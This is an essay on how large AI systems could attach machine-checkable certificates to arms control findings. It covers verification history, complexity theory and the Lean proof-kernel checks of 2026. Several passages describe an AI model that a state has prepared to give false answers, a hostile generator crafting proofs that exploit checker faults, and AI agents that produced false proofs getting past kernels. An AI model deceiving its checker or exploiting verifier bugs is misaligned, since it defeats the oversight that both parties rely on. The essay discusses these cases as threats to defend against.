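# Machine-checkable certificates from AI systems for arms control verification

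## What arms control verification asks, and what a certificate would add

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons. An agreement may cap the number of missiles each side deploys, ban a class of missile, forbid nuclear tests, or commit a state never to build nuclear weapons. The parties are usually rivals, and each wants a way to check whether the others keep their word. Diplomats call this verification. Most experience with it involves nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements.

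Large AI systems can read far more evidence than any team of inspectors, which makes them attractive for arms control verification. But a state has little reason to believe a finding from a rival's AI system. One proposed remedy is a certificate, which is data the AI system attaches to its finding so that a small program that both sides have inspected can confirm it.

### From declaration to finding

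Arms control specialists distinguish verification from monitoring, while in everyday use "verification" covers everything inspectors do. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that monitoring is the gathering of data, and verification is a judgment at the political level on whether a party complies. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, divides the whole process into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

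Treaty language comes first because it defines what counts as compliance. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 31 December 2012, but the text had no agreed definition of those warheads. So each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

Many treaties also require a *declaration*, a state's own account of its treaty-limited items, sites or activities. SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty of 1979, came with a simple database of weapon numbers. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range missiles and bombers, required each side to list numbers and locations in detail, and to notify the other when it moved listed items between declared sites.

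Each state then compares the declaration with what it can observe. It does much of this from outside the other's territory, using satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which treaties call *national technical means*. Sometimes the observed state helps. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, recalls that during the Cold War the superpowers opened the roofs of missile silos as a satellite passed over, so that the other side could see the declared missiles still in place. Inspectors on the ground check what satellites miss. Under START, they could arrive at short notice, pick a missile at random and compare its warhead count with the number in the database. START's successor, New START, entered into force in 2011. In its first eleven months, the two sides exchanged over 1,700 notifications, US inspectors visited Russian facilities 16 times, and Russian inspectors visited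 American ones 17 times.

Analysts sort all of this raw material, judge how reliable it is and compare sources, but the Congressional Research Service acknowledges that the resulting picture will still be unclear in places. At the evaluation stage, political leaders decide whether that picture shows compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, stress that each state did its own analysis and reached its own verdict. The US-Russian treaties gave no outside body this role and set up only joint commissions, where the two states could raise questions and try to settle them.

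One of their cases shows how much can depend on that last stage. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help to run a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials replied that this one was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. The United States raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and made the charge public the next year. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military significance; its builders had apparently chosen the site for convenience. Sharper satellite pictures would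 not have settled the dispute, because the two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose and the meaning of "periphery", not about where the radar stood.

### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is *correct* if what it says is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing the state should have declared. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and counting. Completeness is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out undeclared items everywhere else.

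The difference has shaped the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material out of bombs. These states declare their material and its location, and IAEA inspectors measure it and monitor the facilities. Baker finds that the agency's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more locations.

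The agency reports its conclusions on the two properties separately. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states, of which 137 had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137, but for 61 it could conclude this only of the declared material. A statement by the European Union (2026) to the agency's board gives a newer count, with the broader conclusion still at 75 states and the evaluation unfinished for 63. The agency has wide legal access in all these states, but for nearly half of them it still has not concluded that their declarations are complete.

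Confidence can grow over time, though. When START began, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced, and feared that some would stay hidden. According to the Congressional Research Service, fifteen years of counting had removed most of that worry by 2010. Any missile hidden since before the treaty would by then have been ageing and probably poorly maintained.

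### The standard of effective verification

No treaty has guaranteed that cheating would be detected, and negotiators did not ask for that guarantee. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union might also commit violations that posed no military risk but did political harm, and it wanted "effective" verification to catch those too. In practice, the two standards were much the same when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, who had been a negotiator under Reagan, testified in 1988 for the INF Treaty, which banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said it gave "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could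 not field a militarily meaningful force without some indication reaching Washington. American officials have since used "effective" mostly to mean that a militarily significant violation would be detected in time to respond.

The standard for verification depends on how much cheating would matter militarily. Krass took this approach in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, assuming that total certainty is unobtainable. When two arsenals each have well over a thousand deployed warheads, a few extra change little. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that deployed warheads may have exceeded the New START limit of 1,550 "by a small number during portions of 2024". That would be a breach worth raising, but hardly a threat to anyone's security. Cheating on a scale that did matter would require hidden facilities,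 which cost money and raise the risk of exposure. The cheater might also have less confidence in the hidden weapons. An inspection regime can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain to catch a given violation.

This tolerance shrinks as the permitted number of weapons falls. In a world without nuclear weapons, even a handful would make a big difference, as the New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* points out, and a verifier would probably have to catch nearly every violation. Nonproliferation has a similar problem, since the permitted number is already zero. The other side may not accept the inspections needed for such high confidence.

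Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find this harder when a technology's possible consequences are graver, and fear of a Soviet first strike never quite left American planning. According to the Congressional Research Service, some Americans in the 1970s and 1980s imagined elaborate schemes by which the Soviet Union might hide missiles, and negotiators then sought monitoring provisions that would expose those schemes. By 2002, attitudes had changed so much that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, saw no need for detailed verification in the Moscow Treaty because he believed neither side had an interest in evading it. Certificate designers will probably be more tempted by worst-case thinking than by Rumsfeld's view. A regime would meet the standard for good verification if it left room only for evasions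 too small to matter, and one that demanded proof against every imaginable evasion would never be signed.

### Arms control in late 2026

New START, the last remaining US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, and New START (56.84) ranked second, behind START (58.69). In September 2025, Moscow had offered to respect New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said that this sounded like a good idea but let the deadline pass. Hours after the treaty expired, he called for a new one instead, as Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*.

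The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which almost all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them, remains in force. But its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States, over a draft of only eight pages.

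On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement laid out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) says there are still no negotiations with either Russia or China. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers.

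There is therefore currently no US-Russian treaty that certificates could help verify, although IAEA safeguards and the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests continue to operate. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification have always been political, but they advise doing the technical work now, before a political opening appears.

### The generator and the checker

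AI could help with arms control verification at the analysis stage. The United States and Russia already collect vast amounts of information about each other, which people have to sort and interpret. A capable AI system could compare all the images, inspection reports and material ledgers with one another. A government that wants the results only for its own use can test the system and decide how far to rely on it, but using the results to convince a rival is harder.

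A large AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a short program. The model could pass every test a rival could devise and still give a false answer, either because its owner had prepared it to do so in one particular case or because it was simply wrong. Handing the model over for inspection would not remove these doubts, and it could give away secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work is summarised in a War on the Rocks essay, argue that arms control is rare because the access one side needs to judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a later war. Handing over a model trained on a state's own intelligence files would be an extreme case of this problem. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a similar need in agreements about military AI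 for tools that several parties can trust at once without any nation having to hand over everything.

The proposal divides the work so that nobody has to trust the large AI system that does the analysis. This system, the *generator*, produces a *certificate* with each claim, meaning data that let others confirm the claim without trusting whoever made it. The *checker*, a small program inspected by both sides, takes the claim and the certificate and either accepts or rejects them.

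An example from arithmetic is the claim that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not a prime number, which means that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding those two numbers by hand could take years, but anyone given 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 can multiply them with pencil and paper and see that the claim is true. The pair of factors is the certificate. The checker needs only a few lines of code to test whether both factors are greater than one and whether their product equals the number in the claim. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a supercomputer or an enemy.

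This checker has *soundness*, meaning that no false claim passes it. If the number were prime, no such pair would exist for the generator to supply. Some other checkers can pass a false claim, but only with a stated small probability. This checker rejects a wrong pair even if the claim is true, so a rejection does not show that the claim is false. A failure to find factors also does not show that a number is prime; that claim needs a certificate of a different form.

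Soundness on paper is still not enough, because the checker has to run on a real computer and get its input from somewhere. The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. In the example, it includes the multiplication routine, the computer that runs it, and the number itself. The benefit of the arrangement is that the generator is outside the trusted base. But suppose an inspector had read the number off a seal on a missile container. If the inspector copied it wrongly, or somebody had swapped the seal, the arithmetic would still be correct but the certificate would show nothing about the missile.

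A certificate would be used in the analysis stage of the sequence that runs from treaty language to resolution. Two states that now study the same evidence separately, each with its own experts, could both accept one result. At Krasnoyarsk, a checker could have confirmed that the radar stood more than a certain distance from the border, but only if the treaty had specified a distance. Calculations from the site's coordinates could not have established what the radar was for, and politicians would still have had to decide whether to make an issue of it.

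## Which claims have short proofs

A pair of factors is a useful certificate because multiplying is much easier than factoring. Many other claims have certificates that are easy to check, but nobody has found such a certificate for some claims. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, makes the difference precise.

### Claims and witnesses

Let x be a claim and w a certificate for it, which complexity theorists usually call a *witness*. The checker is a fast test V(x, w) that accepts or rejects. V must accept some short w if x is true, and it must reject every w if x is false. The second condition is called soundness. "Short" and "fast" mean that the length of w and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have such witnesses. *P* is the class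 of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve without a witness.

Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Someone with a full record of Facebook friendships wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

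A list of names cannot prove that no such group exists, and a record of every failed attempt would be too long to read. This claim belongs to the class *co-NP*, which contains the claims that something does not exist when the claim that it does exist is in NP. A false claim in co-NP has a short refutation, which here is the list of 300 names. Most complexity theorists believe that some true claims in co-NP have no short certificate of any kind, though nobody has proved it.

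Some claims that something does not exist have short proofs. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate proving it has no factors other than 1 and itself, though it takes some mathematics to find a positive fact that rules out all other factors at once. A similar kind of proof exists for a problem closer to arms control.

### Matching sightings to declared missiles

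Suppose a state declares six mobile missiles, A to F, and gives their positions at six in the morning. At noon a satellite photographs five missiles on the road at the same moment. The treaty parties have agreed that a mobile missile can travel at most 240 kilometres in six hours. The table gives the road distance in kilometres from each declared position to each sighting, with distances within the limit in bold.

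| Sighting | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **90** | **150** | 410 | 520 | 600 | 680 |
| 2 | 310 | **120** | **225** | 430 | 540 | 590 |
| 3 | **180** | 330 | 470 | 560 | 640 | 700 |
| 4 | 480 | 390 | **200** | **110** | 300 | 350 |
| 5 | 610 | 550 | 380 | 290 | **140** | **210** |

The photographs fit the declaration if each sighting can be paired with a different declared missile within the limit. One certificate is the list 1–B, 2–C, 3–A, 4–D, 5–E, which mathematicians call a *full matching*. The checker looks up the five distances and confirms that none is above 240 and that no letter appears twice.

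Now suppose the state had declared missile C a little further away, 265 kilometres from sighting 2, with everything else unchanged. No full matching would exist. The generator could try all 720 ways of assigning missiles to sightings and report that each one fails, but the other side would have to repeat the work to believe it. A much shorter certificate is that sightings 1, 2 and 3 are within reach of only two declared missiles, A and B. The checker looks up the twelve distances from these three sightings to C, D, E and F, and finds that all are above 240 kilometres. Two missiles cannot account for three sightings, so the photographs contradict the declaration.

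Philip Hall's 1935 theorem implies that a full matching exists exactly when every group of sightings has at least as many declared missiles within reach as it has sightings. So whenever no full matching exists, some group of sightings has too few missiles within reach, and the generator can present that group as the certificate. Both answers to the question therefore have short certificates.

A person can do either check in the example with a pencil in under a minute. With 500 sightings and 1,000 declared missiles, checking a matching takes 500 lookups, and checking a group that is short of missiles takes at most 500,000. An ordinary computer can do either in well under a second. Trying every assignment would be infeasible even with thirty sightings and thirty missiles, which allow more than $10^{32}$ assignments.

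An accepted certificate of inconsistency does not identify the cause. The state may have an undeclared missile or may have misreported a position, an analyst may have mistaken a decoy for a missile, or the 240-kilometre limit may be too low. A full matching does not rule out an undeclared missile, which could have stood where a declared one might have been or sat under a roof while the satellite passed.

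### Algorithms that certify their answers

An algorithm is *certifying* if it outputs, with each answer, a certificate that a simpler program can check. The standard matching algorithm is certifying. In the original example, it might begin by giving each sighting the nearest missile, so that sighting 1 gets A and sighting 2 gets B. Sighting 3 can only use A, which is taken. To free A, the algorithm moves sighting 1 to B and sighting 2 to C, which is free. Sighting 3 then gets A, and the matching grows by one pair.

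In the altered example, C is out of reach, so this chain of moves stops at sighting 2. By then the algorithm has visited sightings 1, 2 and 3 and missiles A and B. These are exactly the sightings and missiles in the certificate of inconsistency, so the failed search produces the certificate without extra computation.

Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can be extended to certify its answer. For 252 and 198, the extended algorithm outputs 18 and the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Division confirms that 18 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 18.

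Software engineers value certifying algorithms because they expose bugs. If the algorithm gives a wrong answer, the checker will normally reject the certificate. An error gets through only if the checker has a fault that happens to hide it, which is unlikely when the two programs are written independently. The risk is greater between rival states, because a state that controls the generator could deliberately search for a certificate that exploits a flaw in the checker.

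The generator does not have to use a certifying algorithm, because the check is the same however the generator found the matching. A large model is hardly necessary for a problem this easy, but some closely related problems are harder.

Suppose the satellite passes at noon and again at 6 p.m., and the limit applies to the whole day's driving. Each declared missile now needs a noon sighting and an evening sighting, and a missile that could reach either one may not be able to reach both within the limit. A list of routes still certifies that the photographs fit the declaration, but nobody knows a counterpart of Hall's theorem that would give a short proof when they do not fit. This problem includes, as a special case, numerical three-dimensional matching, which is among the hardest problems in NP. If all of its "no" answers had short certificates, so would the "no" answers of every other problem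 in NP.

This applies to the puzzle in general, but a particular case can still be easy. If one evening sighting is 600 kilometres from every noon sighting, that fact alone may settle the matter. A capable generator could help by finding a short argument for the case at hand, though one may not exist.

### What random questions add

The checker described so far reads the whole certificate and applies a fixed rule. It can do much more if it is allowed to make random choices and accept a small, known chance of error.

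Suppose two governments each hold a copy of a database of a million numbers, $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and so on, and want to know whether the copies are identical. They pick a random number r, each compute $a_0 + a_1 r + a_2 r^2 + \dots$, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime $2^{61}-1$, and compare results. If the copies differ anywhere, the difference between the two sums is a polynomial in r of degree less than a million, so it is zero for fewer than a million of the roughly $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ possible values of r. The chance that two different copies give the same result is therefore less than one in a trillion, provided nobody could change a copy after learning r.

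*Interactive proofs*, which two groups introduced in 1985, let the checker ask the generator such random questions. For example, suppose a state hands over plans of the road networks at two missile bases, with the names removed and the junctions numbered. Its rival suspects that both plans show the same base with the junctions numbered differently. The state claims that no renumbering turns one plan into the other, and with 50 junctions there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ renumberings to rule out.

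The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the plans, renumbers its junctions at random, and sends the result to the generator, which must identify which plan it came from. If the networks differ, a capable generator can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered plan carries no information about the coin toss, so any answer is right with probability exactly one half. After k independent rounds, the checker accepts a false claim with probability $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds, one in a million for 20 and one in a trillion for 40.

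The figures hold only if the checker makes fresh random choices in every round and the generator cannot see the coin toss. The checker and the generator could have agreed on the tosses beforehand, so a recording of the exchange should not convince anyone else, and each state would have to put its own questions to the generator.

Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include all of co-NP, so the claim that no set of routes fits the two satellite passes has an interactive proof. Shamir's proof relies on the same fact about polynomials as the database comparison. But the method saves work only for the checker. The general method requires the generator to add up a quantity over every possible assignment, which no machine could do for a large puzzle. Some interactive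 proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, reveal nothing except that the claim is true, and some schemes for sealed declarations depend on them.

A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a non-interactive written certificate, formatted so that the checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. By the PCP theorem, proved in 1992, every true claim in NP has such a certificate, which is longer than the ordinary one but still manageable. The checker always accepts a correct certificate. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any certificate with probability at least one half, and k independent rounds reduce the chance of error to at most $2^{-k}$. The number of bits read per round does not depend on the certificate's length.

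Ordinary spot checks are far weaker. If a false matching of 500 sightings contains a single bad pair, checking ten pairs at random would find it only 2 per cent of the time. The special format spreads the information so widely that any certificate for a false claim has faults in a large share of places, and ten rounds of checking have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing them. The generator must fix the whole certificate before it learns which bits the checker will read.

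Inspectors cannot use this technique on physical objects. If one of 500 missiles is not what the state declared it to be, inspecting ten at random gives a 2 per cent chance of finding it, and inspectors cannot rearrange the missiles so that the fault shows up in all of them.

### Finding and checking after October 2026

Dividing the work between a large generator and a small checker makes most sense if certificates are harder to find than to check. Whether this is true in general is the P versus NP question. If P = NP, a computer can quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. AI systems overturned several related beliefs in the autumn of 2026, but they have not settled whether P = NP.

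The most relevant result concerns 3-SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP. It asks whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent grows with n but eventually falls below any fixed positive multiple of n.

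Another AI company, Anthropic, also had a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Its paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that simpler proofs followed within days, and that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages.

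None of this makes certificates easier to find in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the original paper's parameters to calculate that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm tries everything on any input that fits into a computer. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many extra variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the 3-SAT programs already in use.

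P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that they differ from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation. He raised it to 96 in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

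One of the reasons for this confidence is now weaker than the other. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists two. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for the hardest problems in NP and failed. The second is that a fast algorithm for any one of those problems would solve every problem in NP quickly. Repeated failure to find faster algorithms also supported the belief that the textbook methods for two simpler problems, 3SUM and APSP, were essentially the best possible, until Williams (2026) improved on both very slightly in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The second reason never applied to 3SUM or APSP, and it still holds for P versus NP.

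A plain certificate, such as a matching or a pair of factors, would remain sound even if someone proved that P = NP. If the proof gave a practical algorithm, the checker could find its own certificates, and "there is none" claims in co-NP would also become easy to certify. But the algorithm would undermine cryptography, which depends on some things being hard to find. Certificates that use cryptography to keep data hidden are therefore exposed to discoveries of this kind.

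The autumn's results also illustrate the roles of generator and checker. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

### Four kinds of claim

Treaty questions lead to four kinds of claim, which differ in what a checker would need to see.

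The easiest claim to prove is that *something is in the record*, for example that the database lists missile C at a certain depot on 4 March. The entry is the certificate, and it stays short however large the database is. If the database is sorted by serial number, a missing entry is also easy to certify, because adjacent entries 4,117 and 4,119 show that there is no 4,118.

A state may also claim that *every item on an agreed list complies*. The certificate then needs a part for each item, so it grows with the list, but a computer can check millions of items. The parties need the list and a *predicate*, a condition written precisely enough for a program to determine whether given data satisfy it.

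Often the items are physical objects, such as missiles in a forest, and inspectors can visit only a few. The claim that every item on the list complies is then tested by sample. This gives the parties a *detection probability*, the chance that the inspection scheme finds a violation of a given size if there is one. If one of six declared missiles is not where it should be, visiting two at random will reveal this with probability one third. A certificate can confirm that the choice was random and that the inspectors' records meet the predicate, but it cannot raise that probability.

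Finally, a state may claim that *nothing forbidden exists anywhere in its territory*. Like the claim that no 300 Facebook users are all friends, this is a claim of absence, but the Facebook checker has the complete network and is limited only by the amount of work. No database lists the contents of every building and tunnel in a country, so there is no x on which to run the test V, and no advance in complexity theory would supply one. Satellite photographs may contradict a declaration, as the three sightings with only two missiles in reach did, but a full matching of sightings to declared missiles cannot prove that the declaration is complete.

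## The checker both sides inspect

The program that checks a matching of missiles to sightings only looks up distances and makes sure that no letter appears twice. Other treaty claims will need longer arguments, and two governments can hardly inspect a new program for every kind of argument. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing their arguments in a fixed formal language, so that one small program can check arguments on any subject.

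### How a proof kernel works

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are *proof assistants*, programs in which people and AI systems write formal proofs. Most of a proof assistant's code helps users find a proof. The finished proof is the certificate, and the checker is a much smaller program, the *kernel*, which goes through the proof step by step. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. The rest of the code can therefore contain mistakes, and the proof can come from anyone, including a rival's AI system.

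Lean's kernel works out what each piece of a proof establishes. Suppose a treaty exempts any canister lighter than 30 kilograms from inspection, and a state claims that canister 12 is exempt. The certificate has two pieces. The first is the treaty rule, which turns a proof that a canister weighs less than 30 kilograms into a proof that the same canister is exempt. The second is a proof that canister 12, listed at 28 kilograms, weighs less than 30. The kernel checks that the second piece proves what the rule requires for canister 12, derives that the canister is exempt, and compares this result with the state's claim. If the second piece had been about canister 21, the kernel would have rejected the certificate at the first check. A long proof may take millions of such steps, but the kernel checks them all with the same fixed set of rules.

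Every proof starts from *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. A generator that could add its own axiom could assume the claim, so the checker also has to list the axioms each proof uses. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses the same three axioms throughout.

One fault in the kernel can make its verdicts worthless. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a *soundness bug* as a fault that lets someone prove a false statement, and points out that a proof of one contradiction gives a proof of anything. Suppose a kernel accepted 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 50 and adding 1,550 gives 1,550 = 1,600, so a state with 1,600 warheads could "prove" that it respected a limit of 1,550.

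### The check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every input at which the function equals zero is a complex number with real part ½. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

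Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, so the communities applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from earlier that month.

The first criterion is that the formal statement matches the informal one. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines in Lean because those lines use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had already examined. Treaty obligations have no such vetted library, so their formal statements are harder to get right.

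The second is that the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) reports a separate build that took 52 hours on a 20-core machine.

The third is that the code proves the right statement, since a library could prove a different statement under the same name. Volunteers stated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement.

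The last is that the proof is valid. For this check, the communities used the exported proof, a file of 61.6 GB that contains only data and no code to run. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how far the checkers had got by late evening on the day of release:

| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
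| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, a checker written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted all compiled files; still working on the export |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined the export because they did not support one definition in it |

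The communities' statement the next day listed Lean's own kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export.

A critic named Nielsen objected that the proof was empty. One condition in it was supposed to express a fact about geometry but was defined as "true", so it could never fail. Schiller traced all 1,478,219 items on which the final theorem depends and confirmed that this condition was among them, but found no sign that any conclusion in the proof relied on it. A trivial step does not invalidate a proof. A valid proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still valid if it includes the step 2 = 2. Schiller names three broad ways in which such a proof can fail: the statement is not the intended one, something has bypassed the kernel, or the checking software is itself faulty. Two states should expect similar disputes, because their experts will find odd-looking passages in any long machine-written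 proof. It would help to agree beforehand which objections count.

A rival state would still have had reason to complain about how the checks were done. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped find the proof and had written con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines of an earlier Anthropic proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Mathematicians can tolerate such arrangements when many other people repeat the work independently. A government would insist on its own equipment, which it could afford because con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory for the Riemann export, an amount an ordinary server can have.

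### Kernel faults in 2026

People had found very few serious faults in Lean's kernel until 2026, when, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding them. Other proof assistants had the same problem. In March, seven separate ways to prove a false theorem came to light in Rocq. On 22 July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault mattered only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel.

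Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated faults. Lean's kernel lacked a check on one part of certain nested definitions, which its developers added within an hour of the report. Kumar's copy of nanoda failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that fault, but his copy was a week out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda fault.

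Two checkers give less protection against a hostile generator than against honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that a single proof can exploit a different fault in each checker.

OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity and other internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, lists several repairs:

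| Fault | Repair | Would nanoda have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to earlier comparisons could change later answers | A simpler store that keeps each comparison separate | Yes |
| The test for whether an expression is a statement could give the wrong answer | A stricter test | No, it had the same fault |
| A counter used in managing memory could overflow | Protection against the overflow | Yes |
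| Old versions of an arithmetic library made errors in rare cases | Lean now requires a newer version | Yes, if it did not use the same library |

An OpenAI agent produced two false proofs that relied on the first of these faults, and nanoda rejected both. The last two faults were in software beneath the kernel, and that software is also part of the trusted base.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticises Lean's approach from the perspective of Isabelle. Paulson thought that storing complete proofs wasted memory and, as of 30 July, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that got past a kernel. The faults in the table soon provided counterexamples. States would also need the stored proof so that a rival could repeat the check without running the other side's code, which matters less to mathematicians. In the design Paulson prefers, the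 kernel checks each step while the program builds the proof, and no complete proof needs to remain afterwards.

Paulson's other criticism, which is more useful for arms control, is that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, including the nested ones behind the Collatz fault. Simpler logics start with a few principles and derive the rest from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Most treaty claims that a program can check are about sums, lists and distances. They do not need everything Lean offers, so two governments could choose a smaller logic and have less code to inspect.

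### Checkers with a proof of their own

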